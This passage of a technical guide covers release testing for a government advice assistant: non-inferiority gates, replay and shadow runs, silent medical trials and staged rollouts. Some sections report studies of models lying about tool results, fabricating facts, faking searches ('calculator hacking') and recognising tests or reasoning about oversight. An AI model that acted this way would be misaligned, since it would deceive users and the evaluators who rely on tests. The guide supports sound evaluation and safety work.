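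De Jesus's gate also has a 10-question sample for quick trials. A specialised prompt raised Claude Sonnet's score on it from 90% to 100%, a gain of one question. The Wilson intervals overlap, at 60% to 98% before the change and 72% to 100% after it. De Jesus sensibly accepts only full runs as evidence for a release.

### The non-inferiority test

For the comparison with the incumbent, the agency wants to know whether the candidate could be worse by more than the margin. Suppose people have labelled both versions' answers to the 1,000 questions in each slice. Questions that both versions got right, or both got wrong, do not affect the difference. Staff need only two counts: *b*, the answers that are newly wrong, and *c*, the answers that are newly right. With *n* questions,

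change in error rate = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n

Of the 1,000 answers to rare questions, 90 are newly wrong and 50 newly right, so the error rate rises 4 points, from 15% to 19%. The standard error of this change is √(0.14 − 0.0016)/√1,000, or 1.2 points. If the agency had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, it would have calculated 1.7 points. Miller notes that pairing reduces the standard error without requiring more answers.

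The agency then subtracts and adds 1.645 standard errors to get a lower and an upper limit, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The candidate passes in a slice if the upper limit is below the margin and fails if the lower limit is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

| Slice | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in error rate | Limits | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
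| Common questions in English | 10 | 15 | −0.5 points | −1.3 to 0.3 | 1 point | Pass |
| Rare questions in English | 90 | 50 | +4.0 points | 2.1 to 5.9 | 2 points | Fail |
| Questions in other languages | 60 | 60 | 0 | −1.8 to 1.8 | 2 points | Pass |

Weighted by traffic, the candidate's overall error rate is 3.27%, down from 3.4%. Each day it would give 225 fewer wrong answers on common questions and 160 more on rare ones, a net reduction of 65. The agency would release it if the gate used only the average, but under the rule for slices it keeps the incumbent.

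The verdicts for rare questions and for other languages are close. Without pairing, the limits for rare questions would be 1.2 and 6.8, and the result would be inconclusive. If the agency allowed each limit only a 2.5% chance of error, both results would be inconclusive. Staff therefore have to set both the confidence level and the margin in advance.

### Two rules that ask something else

Many teams would release a candidate unless a test showed that it was significantly worse. Unlike the non-inferiority rule, this "no detected harm" rule puts the burden of proof on showing harm, so the less data a team collects, the easier it is to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was 2.2 points worse than the incumbent in one of 32 slices, against a tolerance of 2 points. With 512 questions per slice, the candidate passed the "no detected harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and an exact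 non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The rule would catch larger declines more often, since harm just beyond the tolerance is the hardest to detect, but a release gate should also block candidates that only slightly exceed its stated limit.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) shows the same problem with real models. It used 413 legal questions to compare twelve pairs of models next to each other on its leaderboard, and found a significant difference in only two pairs. In one of the other pairs, Kimi K2.6 passed 33 questions that Grok 4.3 failed, and Grok passed 32 that Kimi failed. Although these counts are nearly equal, the upper limit for Grok's shortfall is about 3.5 points, so an organisation with a 2-point margin could not safely replace Kimi with Grok on this evidence.

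The opposite approach is to require proof of improvement. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small model in several rounds to predict what computer programs print. Each new version had to beat its predecessor on an exact sign test. If two versions are equally good, an answer whose correctness changes is as likely to become right as wrong, so the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided. The narrowest pass had 67 newly right answers and 36 newly wrong ones, a result that a fair coin would match or beat about 15 times in 10,000.

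This gate suits repeated training, where a new version must be shown to be more accurate before it replaces the old one. The agency's candidate would fail it in every slice. On common questions, for example, its result could too easily be chance, since a fair coin would produce 15 or more heads in 25 throws 21% of the time. The agency might also want a candidate that is no more accurate but costs half as much. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends a non-inferiority test when a new model has practical advantages that its accuracy score does not reflect.

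### Related questions

The formulas above assume that the questions were drawn independently. This holds for questions drawn one at a time from the logs, even if several concern the same page, but not for questions that staff write in batches of five per page or translate into several languages. If the candidate misreads a page, it may get all five of that page's questions wrong, and those five results give little more information than one.

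Miller calculated standard errors on public tests with and without an allowance for clusters of related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, it was nearly twice the simple one.

When clusters have equal size *m* and results within a cluster have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the agency's questions in each slice came from 200 pages, five to a page, and ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 1.34. The common questions would still pass, but the other two verdicts would become inconclusive. Schröder's results weakened in the same way. The 889 test programs came from 25 templates. In the last round, all four parallel training runs passed the sign test, but only one of the four 95% intervals excluded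 zero when the analysis allowed for the templates.

### How many questions the gate needs

A gate can be safe and still be useless, if it turns away nearly every good candidate. Power is the chance that a test will detect what it is looking for. Here it is the chance that a candidate no worse than the incumbent will pass. The number of questions needed in a slice is approximately

n = (1.645 + z)² × share of answers that change / margin²

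where *z* is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. In the slice for other languages, 12% of the answers changed and the margin is 2 points, so 80% power takes 6.18 × 0.12/0.0004, or about 1,850 questions. With 1,000, an equally good candidate would pass only 57% of the time.

The candidate has to pass on all three slices, which makes passing the gate even less likely. If the same shares of answers changed but the candidate was exactly as accurate as the incumbent on every slice, it would pass about 19% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the agency would need roughly 2,400 common questions, 3,400 rare ones and 2,900 in other languages. Miller's general advice is that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation for detecting a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power. The agency needs more because it is testing for a 2-point margin on several slices at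 once.

An equally good candidate will usually fail on a small slice. With 200 Somali questions and a 2-point margin, it would pass about one time in five, even if only 12% of the answers changed. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they applied their gate to a real task, recognizing handwritten digits. With about 36 test images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points, the gate rejected every candidate in every run, including those whose training had raised average accuracy.

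If no more questions are available, the agency can ask each one several times and average the results. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The extra answers reduce only the randomness in the model's replies, not the randomness in which questions were drawn, and people or a judge have to label them all. If half of the variation in the agency's results came from the model's replies, four answers to each of 1,000 questions would give about the same precision as single answers to 1,600.

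Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, because this can change the accuracy itself. In one of Miller's constructed examples, setting the temperature to zero raises accuracy from 67% to 75%.

### Setting the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixes the margin before any data are seen, as regulators require for drug trials of the same design, and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also allows a margin based on data, if those data are kept separate from the test data. The agency could use its development questions as the separate data.

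It helps to convert each margin into additional wrong answers a day. The one-point margin on common questions allows 450, the two-point margin on rare questions allows 80, and the two-point margin in other languages allows 20. The margin for common questions therefore allows the most additional errors, although it looks the strictest. A candidate at the limit in all three slices would raise the daily total from 1,700 to 2,250. The agency should either tighten the margin for common questions or also test the overall error rate. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing the overall rate if an overall decline would be unacceptable. In the example, the upper limit for the overall rate is a rise of 0.6 points, so the candidate would satisfy a 1-point margin but not a half-point one.

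The report should also state how much the verdict depends on the margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed models write code as well as larger versions. It used a margin of 3 points and found that its main verdicts were the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1. In two of the three model sizes for which it gives a further test, the result narrowly missed the 5% significance level, at 0.051. The agency's candidate passes in other languages with any margin above 1.8 points and fails on rare questions with any margin below 2.06. Reporting these thresholds shows readers that a slightly different margin would have mattered.

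Article 9(8) of the EU's AI Act will require providers to test high-risk AI systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose, but it lets providers choose them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An assistant that only explains the rules is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses people's entitlement could well be.

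### Many slices and several candidates

The agency could divide its traffic into 24 slices by language, education and nation. If it blocked any candidate that was significantly worse at the 5% level in at least one slice, a candidate with no real change would have a 71% chance of being wrongly blocked. The standard remedy is a correction such as Holm–Bonferroni, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With 24 slices, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23, and so on.

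That correction reduces false alarms by making real harm harder to detect. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the "no detected harm" rule released the harmful candidate 92.7% of the time with one slice and 99.7% with 32, partly because of a similar correction.

The non-inferiority gate needs no correction for the number of slices. A harmful candidate can get through only by passing in the slice where it does harm, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other slices there are. Extra slices do reduce power, though. Even with a 95% chance of passing in each of 24 slices, an equally good candidate would pass in all of them only 29% of the time. The agency could apply the formal test to its three main slices and Somali, and treat a bad result in any other slice as a reason to label more questions there.

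Testing several candidates on the same questions needs a correction, because each one is another chance for a bad version to pass by chance. With 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerance, Zhang and colleagues found that at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. It is simpler to choose one candidate using the development questions and test only that one on the held-out half. For teams that need to rank several models at once, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered method to any number of models.

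### Newly wrong answers

In other languages, the candidate has the same error rate as the incumbent, but it gives wrong answers to 60 of the 800 questions that the incumbent answered correctly. Across all three slices, the candidate would give about 870 newly wrong answers a day and 935 newly right ones. Sheng and Lu call the newly wrong answers negative flips.

A newly wrong answer can do more harm than an old one, though not to someone who asks only once, because it contradicts what the assistant told returning users and what advisers still repeat from last month. A claimant who hears first that a bursary doesn't count as income and then that it does may reasonably stop trusting either answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing average accuracy in each slice does not protect against such reversals.

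Schröder found that in the final round of training, the new versions missed between 14% and 30% of the questions that their predecessors had got right, although each scored higher overall. Much of that was chance, since two models with the same average accuracy, trained on the same data with different random seeds, differed on a similar number of answers.

A limit on newly wrong answers therefore needs a baseline. The agency can run the current model twice on the same questions and count the answers that change from right to wrong. If 40 of the 800 do, only about 20 of the candidate's 60 newly wrong answers are due to the change of model. Schröder made the same check before the main test and found no changed answers, because the models ran with randomness turned off.

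The gate can also include a check for serious new errors. People who did not build the candidate could read the newly wrong answers and mark any that would make someone lose a payment or miss a deadline. The rule has to include a limit, set beforehand, on the number of marked answers.

### When the result is inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, includes the third verdict. It returns "pass" if the whole Wilson interval is at or above the pass mark, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. At a mark of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs has an interval of about 79% to 96%, which is inconclusive. At the same 90% success rate, 100 runs are still too few to pass, but 200 are just enough. Claude Sonnet's 81.3% on FinanceBench would have been inconclusive too.

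The framework sends inconclusive results to a person instead of blocking the release, which Bhardwaj presents as a practical compromise. When it compares a version with an earlier one, it does not pair their answers. The new version passes if it is not significantly worse and the test had enough power to detect a decline of a chosen size. The power requirement removes the worst fault of the "no detected harm" rule, but without pairing, meeting it takes many questions. For the agency's questions in other languages, 80% power to detect a 2-point rise would take over 5,000.

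An agency with an inconclusive result can keep the incumbent or test again. If it tests again, it needs new questions and a plan made beforehand. Two tests at the 5% level let a harmful candidate through up to 10% of the time, so a gate that allows a second attempt should run each test at 2.5%. Adding questions until the candidate passes would let harmful candidates through more often. Repeated testing is a bigger problem with live traffic, because results arrive every day. If engineers change the candidate after a failure, Zhang and colleagues treat the repaired version as a new attempt, which also needs new questions.

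The agency could make one such repair to its failed candidate by using the new model for common questions and the incumbent for everything else. This would lower the overall error rate to 2.95% if software could always recognise rare questions as they arrived, but it would sometimes be wrong. The combined system is a new candidate, so the agency would need to test it before relying on the 2.95% figure.

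### Who may override the rule

Some failures should stop a release automatically, and others should only prompt a closer look. *CRAFT* (Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for an analytics assistant that Amazon's advertising business plans to release. Code that fails to run and wrong final answers block the release, while weaker signals, such as forgetting a condition the user set earlier, lead to further review. The paper reports the assistant's results as changes against a fixed baseline.

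The gate also has to be able to stop a release. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection prevents the next step. In the agency, the software that directs traffic to a new version should require a recorded pass or override before sending any.

Someone must be able to override the rule. A vendor may withdraw the incumbent on a fixed date, after which a "keep the incumbent" verdict can't be followed. A change in the law may make thousands of the incumbent's answers wrong overnight. De Jesus leaves the final sign-off with people even when every automated check passes, so they can also hold back a candidate that passed.

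A named person who answers for the service to the public should decide whether to override the rule, not the team that built the candidate. The record should include the reason, the slices that failed, the expected number of extra wrong answers a day and the date the override expires. For the agency's candidate, a director could point to 65 fewer wrong answers a day, but the record would also have to include the 160 more for people with rare questions, whom the rule was written to protect.

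## Replaying past traffic and running the new model in parallel

The agency's candidate failed its release gate on rare questions. Suppose the engineers improve its search and it then passes on a fresh set of 3,000 questions. That set is still only 6% as large as one day's traffic, and most of its questions stand alone, whereas people often send several messages in a row. Before any user depends on the candidate, the agency can test it on real conversations by replaying old ones or sending it copies of live requests.

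### How the two methods work

A replay has four steps:

1. Engineers draw stored conversations at random and pick one user message in each.
2. They keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and delete everything after it.
3. The candidate writes the next reply, using the prompt, search software and settings it would have in live use.
4. People or a judge label the reply.

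In a shadow run, the candidate model answers a copy of each live request, and software stores its reply without showing it to the user. The candidate has to run separately from the current model so that a slow or failing candidate cannot delay the user's answer.

| | Replay | Shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Past ones, as many as the agency wants | Today's, at the rate people ask them |
| Source pages | Saved copies, or pages that may have changed | The same live pages for both versions |
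| Time needed | Hours | Days or weeks |
| Computing cost | Depends on the sample | Up to the cost of a second service |
| Also tests | Nothing further | Response times and behaviour under load |

If an answer costs the agency 1p in computing, replaying 10,000 conversations costs £100. A shadow run on all traffic costs £500 a day, or £7,000 for two weeks. Copying only one in ten English requests, but every request in other languages, would cut the daily cost to £59. With either method, labelling costs much more than computing.

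### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tested whether a very large replay could forecast how a model would behave after release. They sampled user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations and had the candidate model write the next reply to each. They then ran an automated audit of the replies to find kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list. For every kind they wanted to track, they wrote grading instructions, which they then kept fixed. They used the share of replies that a judge flagged as the forecast.

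After the release, they ran the same judge with the same instructions on real traffic and compared the observed rate with the forecast. A stricter judge could have made an accurate forecast look too low. They also checked whether the audit had missed any important new kind of misbehaviour.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool returned. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they filed forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and filed new forecasts in April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

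### How good the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a given kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where it found no violations by any of the models and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

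Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so an organisation cannot restrict the method to the cases where it works best.

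Four of the categories are close to the agency's concerns. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the previous rate alone. Its largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment showed that the method would have revealed it before release. The method can therefore find a new problem but still badly misjudge how common it will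 be.

### Fabricated facts are not all false answers

The study measured misbehaviour, not factual accuracy in general. A "fabricated fact" is a statement that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. If the agency's assistant reads an outdated page and reports a £13 fee, with nothing in its reasoning to indicate that the fee is wrong, the answer is false but doesn't count as a fabricated fact. The results therefore don't show how well a replay would forecast the agency's error rate.

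Even for fabricated facts in this narrow sense, the forecast was poor. The rate was forecast to fall by more than half, but it rose by a fifth. Errors by the judge may explain part of the gap. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it does not consider the increases forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol particularly high-risk, because the overall rate of fabricated facts is very low and the judge for that category is known to be less precise. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.2% of good replies, about 200 of the 322 flags in the table would be false.

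A factual replay has an advantage here because wrong answers are much more common. The agency's current model gives 3,400 wrong answers per 100,000 questions, about ten times GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, or about four days of the agency's traffic.

### Recreating the live service

Most of the largest forecasting errors came from the test environment. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. When a model replays its own traffic, the users' messages are the same, so a large gap between the replayed and live rates suggests that the test runs differently from the live service. If the test environment had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects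 that the main problem was that the test generated replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

Before testing any candidate, an agency can check its replay setup by replaying the incumbent on last week's conversations and labeling samples of both the replayed answers and the ones users received. If 5% of the replayed answers are wrong but only 3.4% of the live ones, something is missing from the replay, perhaps part of the search index. The agency should also compare the candidate's replay with the incumbent's replay instead of the stored answers, so that any remaining fault affects both versions.

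OpenAI made both comparisons for GPT-5.6. When it replayed GPT-5.5's traffic through the same model, the resulting rates differed from the live rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, the group that includes fabricated facts. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the card, because the simulation had changed too much since it made them.

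Changes to source pages are a common cause of mismatched answers when an assistant relies on retrieval. If a fee rose on 1 February, a March replay of a January question will produce the new figure, and a judge that compares it with the January answer will report a conflict. As with the evaluation set, both versions need a saved copy of the official pages, but for a replay the copy must date from when the question was asked. Few organisations have such a copy of the open web, so an assistant that searches the web is easier to test in a shadow run.

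What people ask also changes over time. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation within a deployment. Recent conversations are therefore a better basis for a replay than a sample from the whole past year.

### Tools that must not act twice

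Suppose the agency's assistant can also book a telephone call with an adviser. In a shadow run, the incumbent books a call for the user, and the candidate books a second one while working on the copy. In a replay, the candidate might book a call for someone who solved their problem months ago. Engineers can let the candidate search and read as usual, but they have to intercept any action that changes something and return a fake confirmation.

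That is easy for a booking but difficult for a coding agent, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task, with each use depending on what it did before. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and live services that it could read but not change.

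To measure realism, they showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI later repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Sol also as the examiner, and the rate was 42%.

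### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it will with the public. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conversations from standard evaluations. Its reasoning relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it misjudged, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

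A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while answering, so the team also looked for reasoning about oversight in GPT-5.2's own answers. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones, and 0.8% to 76% of answers in standard evaluations, depending on the group of evaluations.

Nobody has shown that a model gets more facts right when it recognises a test, but the obvious clues are easy to remove. The agency can send its evaluation questions in the same form as live requests, without additions such as "Give only the amount". If the candidate does much better on the evaluation set than in a replay of similar questions, it may have recognised the test, or the references may fit the evaluation questions too neatly.

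### Consent, and public conversations for outsiders

People write to the agency about debts, illness and immigration because they need an answer. If the candidate model comes from a different vendor, a replay sends their messages to a company they may never have heard of, and a shadow run does so as soon as they submit them. The agency needs a legal basis and a contract before it starts either test, and it should remove identifying details from the messages before sending them.

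Exclusions can bias a replay, just as they can bias an evaluation set. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers' traffic and the conversations of users who had not consented. If people with complicated cases are more likely to refuse consent or attach a file, a replay will make an assistant look better than it is.

Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free use of ChatGPT models in return for letting their conversations be published. OpenAI's newer models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, and the researchers compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic.

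Across the models that Williams and colleagues compared, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, and forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic by 1.75. For a behaviour that occurs 100 times in 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of 41 or 244. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful to an auditor who has no better data, but they would often mislead someone choosing between two similar models.

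About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, including fabricated facts. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be chance.

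Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have been "marking its own homework". A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the agreement doesn't rule out favouritism.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals call a shadow run a silent trial, and McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) treat the two terms as equivalent in *Artificial intelligence in context*. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as testing a system on new cases in its intended clinical setting without affecting patient care.

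In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) ran a parallel test of a new version of a program that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The existing version used measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. In the new version, a language model also read the clinical notes when the estimate from these measurements was uncertain. The new version ran for six weeks in two emergency departments in San Diego, with its alerts hidden from staff, and the researchers evaluated both versions on the same 754 visits.

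| | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program, silent trial | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| With the language model, silent trial | 70.8% | 58.2% |
| With the language model, stored records from 2023 | 72.1% | 52.9% |

The live results were close to those on stored records, even though doctors had often not finished their notes when the model read them. A replay of completed records would not have tested the model on unfinished notes. But only 139 of the visits involved sepsis, so the share of cases caught has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points, and a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

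The 58.2% may also make the system look better than it was. In uncertain cases, the system could raise an alarm if severe sepsis was among its five most likely diagnoses. But under the paper's scoring rule, an alarm for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first.

Clinicians can also test a model without letting it influence their decisions. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore used a chatbot that advises on preparing patients for surgery. They could ask it a question only after finalising their own decision, and then recorded whether its advice matched what they had agreed with the senior physician. The agency's telephone advisers could similarly answer the caller first and read the candidate model's answer afterwards.

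Some medical predictions can eventually be checked against the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run of a program, not a language model, that predicted how long children would stay in hospital. The researchers stored predictions for 1,052 admissions and compared them with the actual stays. But no later event will show the agency whether an answer about a bursary was right, so somebody has to label it.

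The labels for medical advice are often only a proxy as well. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, a 2026 study of 493 past admissions, calls its design "shadow-mode", though it is a replay by the definitions used here. The model's antibiotic choices followed a set of prescribing rules more closely than the clinicians' did. The paper warns against reading this as evidence of safety or clinical superiority, because the study measured no patient outcomes.

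Approval procedures vary. The San Diego researchers had a waiver of patient consent, while the Singapore hospital classed its study as quality assessment and required no ethics review. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, researchers in the United States should expect a faster form of ethics review and a formal decision on whether the system is a medical device. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how researchers run them.

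### Reviewing disagreements

A shadow run on all its traffic would give the agency 50,000 pairs of answers a day but no reference answers. A judge can mark a pair as conflicting if the answers disagree on a fact or condition, or if one version answered and the other abstained. Suppose it marks 3,000 pairs as conflicting and 47,000 as agreeing. Staff draw 300 conflicting and 470 agreeing pairs at random, and people label both answers in each pair without knowing which version produced each answer.

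| | Conflicting pairs reviewed | Agreeing pairs reviewed | Estimated pairs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the incumbent wrong | 90 | 0 | 900 |
| Only the candidate wrong | 75 | 0 | 750 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 6 | 800 |
| Both right | 115 | 464 | 47,550 |

Each conflicting pair in the sample represents ten pairs, and each agreeing pair represents 100. The incumbent therefore gave about 1,700 wrong answers and the candidate about 1,550.

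If staff had reviewed only the conflicts, they would have found the same difference of 150, because errors that both versions make don't affect the difference. But they would have estimated 1,100 wrong answers for the incumbent and 950 for the candidate, missing 600 that both versions got wrong in the same way. Staff can therefore tell which version is better from the conflicts alone, provided that the judge finds them all, but not whether either version meets a pass mark.

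Two versions can easily agree on a false answer. They may read the same outdated page, misread the same ambiguous sentence, or have learned the same mistake from similar training data. If their errors within each slice were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 150 questions a day instead of 800. A judge that has learned the same mistake won't flag it, so people should check the agreeing pairs against the official pages.

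The samples in this example are too small for a firm conclusion. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 100 more wrong answers a day with the candidate to 400 fewer. Labelling 1,200 conflicts, drawn from a whole week, would halve that range. The six shared errors could reflect anywhere from about 280 to 1,300 a day. Staff can also oversample conflicts in Somali or about sums of money, as long as they weight the results accordingly.

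What people can learn depends on which disagreements they review. In the San Diego trial, two physicians examined 50 of the system's false alarms, with a third available to settle any differences. They differed on only one patient and concluded that in 31 cases (62%) there had been reason to suspect a bacterial infection when the alarm sounded. Many of the false alarms may therefore have been useful warnings. The physicians, who were among the paper's authors, did not similarly review the patients for whom the system had raised no alarm.

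### What happens after a different answer

When a later question in a conversation is replayed, the candidate receives the incumbent's earlier answers as if it had written them itself. It may then repeat a mistake it would not have made, or build on a good answer it would not have given. The user's later questions may also depend on the incumbent's answers. Suppose a user asks what it costs to register a company, the incumbent replies "£100", and the user asks "Can I pay by cheque?" If the candidate had replied instead, with "£100 online, or £124 by post", the user might have asked something else or nothing at all.

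A shadow run has the same problem from the second message onward, because the user is responding to the incumbent's answers. Engineers could put the candidate's first answer into its copy of the conversation, but then the user's next message would follow an answer the user never read.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Factual errors may behave differently, since Fan and colleagues found that up to a fifth of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A model can play the user in multi-turn tests, but its replies are guesses about what people would write.

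Neither method shows whether people will believe a wrong answer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians could see a language model's advice. Physicians who reviewed the records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. A silent trial could have found those too, but it could not have shown that 67 of the harmful recommendations would end up in the clinicians' final notes. It also could not have shown that the advice would lead clinicians to remove all the risk from their initial plans in 118 cases, which may overlap with the 115.

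Better answers may also fail to improve people's lives. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre, reports that in a randomised trial in Kenya, AI support improved clinical notes and treatment plans but made no measurable difference to patients' short-term outcomes. To measure such effects, researchers have to show the answers to some people and withhold them from others. In an intensive-care trial listed by MedPath, a language model produces a diagnosis and treatment advice for every patient, but doctors see this advice for only one of the two patient groups. Reviewers who do not know which group a patient was in will then count the medical errors in both.

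## Moving live traffic in stages

The agency has to show the candidate's answers to some of the public to find out what people do with them. If the repaired candidate has done well in its replay and shadow run, it will answer 5% of all questions, or 2,500 a day, in the canary. The ramp will then raise that share in steps.

### Who gets the candidate's answers

Staff can use the candidate first. They know the benefit rules, so they are more likely than the public to notice a wrong answer and less likely to act on one, but they ask clearly worded questions and use the official names. Volunteers ask about their own circumstances, though they may be more confident than most users. Starting in one region lets the agency brief the local telephone advisers, but a canary confined to England could not reveal an answer that applies English prescription charges to Scotland. Each of these choices limits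 the harm from a bad candidate, but the agency has to draw users at random to estimate the error rate for the public as a whole.

A staged rollout should assign users to the candidate model, not single requests. Software can convert each account or device number into a number from 0 to 99 and give users numbered 0 to 4 the candidate's answers for the whole stage. If it instead assigned 5% of requests separately, nearly one four-message conversation in five would contain an answer from the candidate, and almost none would come wholly from it. Users could get contradictory answers within a minute, and nobody could tell which version had caused a later mistake. Sadeghian and colleagues assigned single items in their simulated canaries, but those items were separate predictions, not parts of a conversation.

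Users with 5 to 9 can form the control group, which stays on the incumbent. Google's automated system, described in *Canary Analysis* (2018), tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than such a group, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. In its guide, Google warns against replacing the old version outright and comparing the days before with the days after, because anything else that changed in between will look like an effect of the release. It also warns that a faulty canary can affect the control. For example, if the agency's two versions shared a store of recent answers, control users could receive the candidate's mistakes.

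### Why users' reactions reveal little about accuracy

People usually ask the assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so they are unlikely to notice a wrong one. Even professionals miss errors, as the Kenyan clinicians did when they let harmful recommendations into their final notes.

Complaints are therefore a very weak signal. If the candidate's error rate were 4.4% instead of 3.4%, the canary would produce 25 extra wrong answers a day. If users noticed one in ten of those errors, and one in ten of those users complained, the agency would get one extra complaint every four days. Some complaints would also arrive too late to help, because a person told the wrong deadline may find out only when a claim is refused weeks later.

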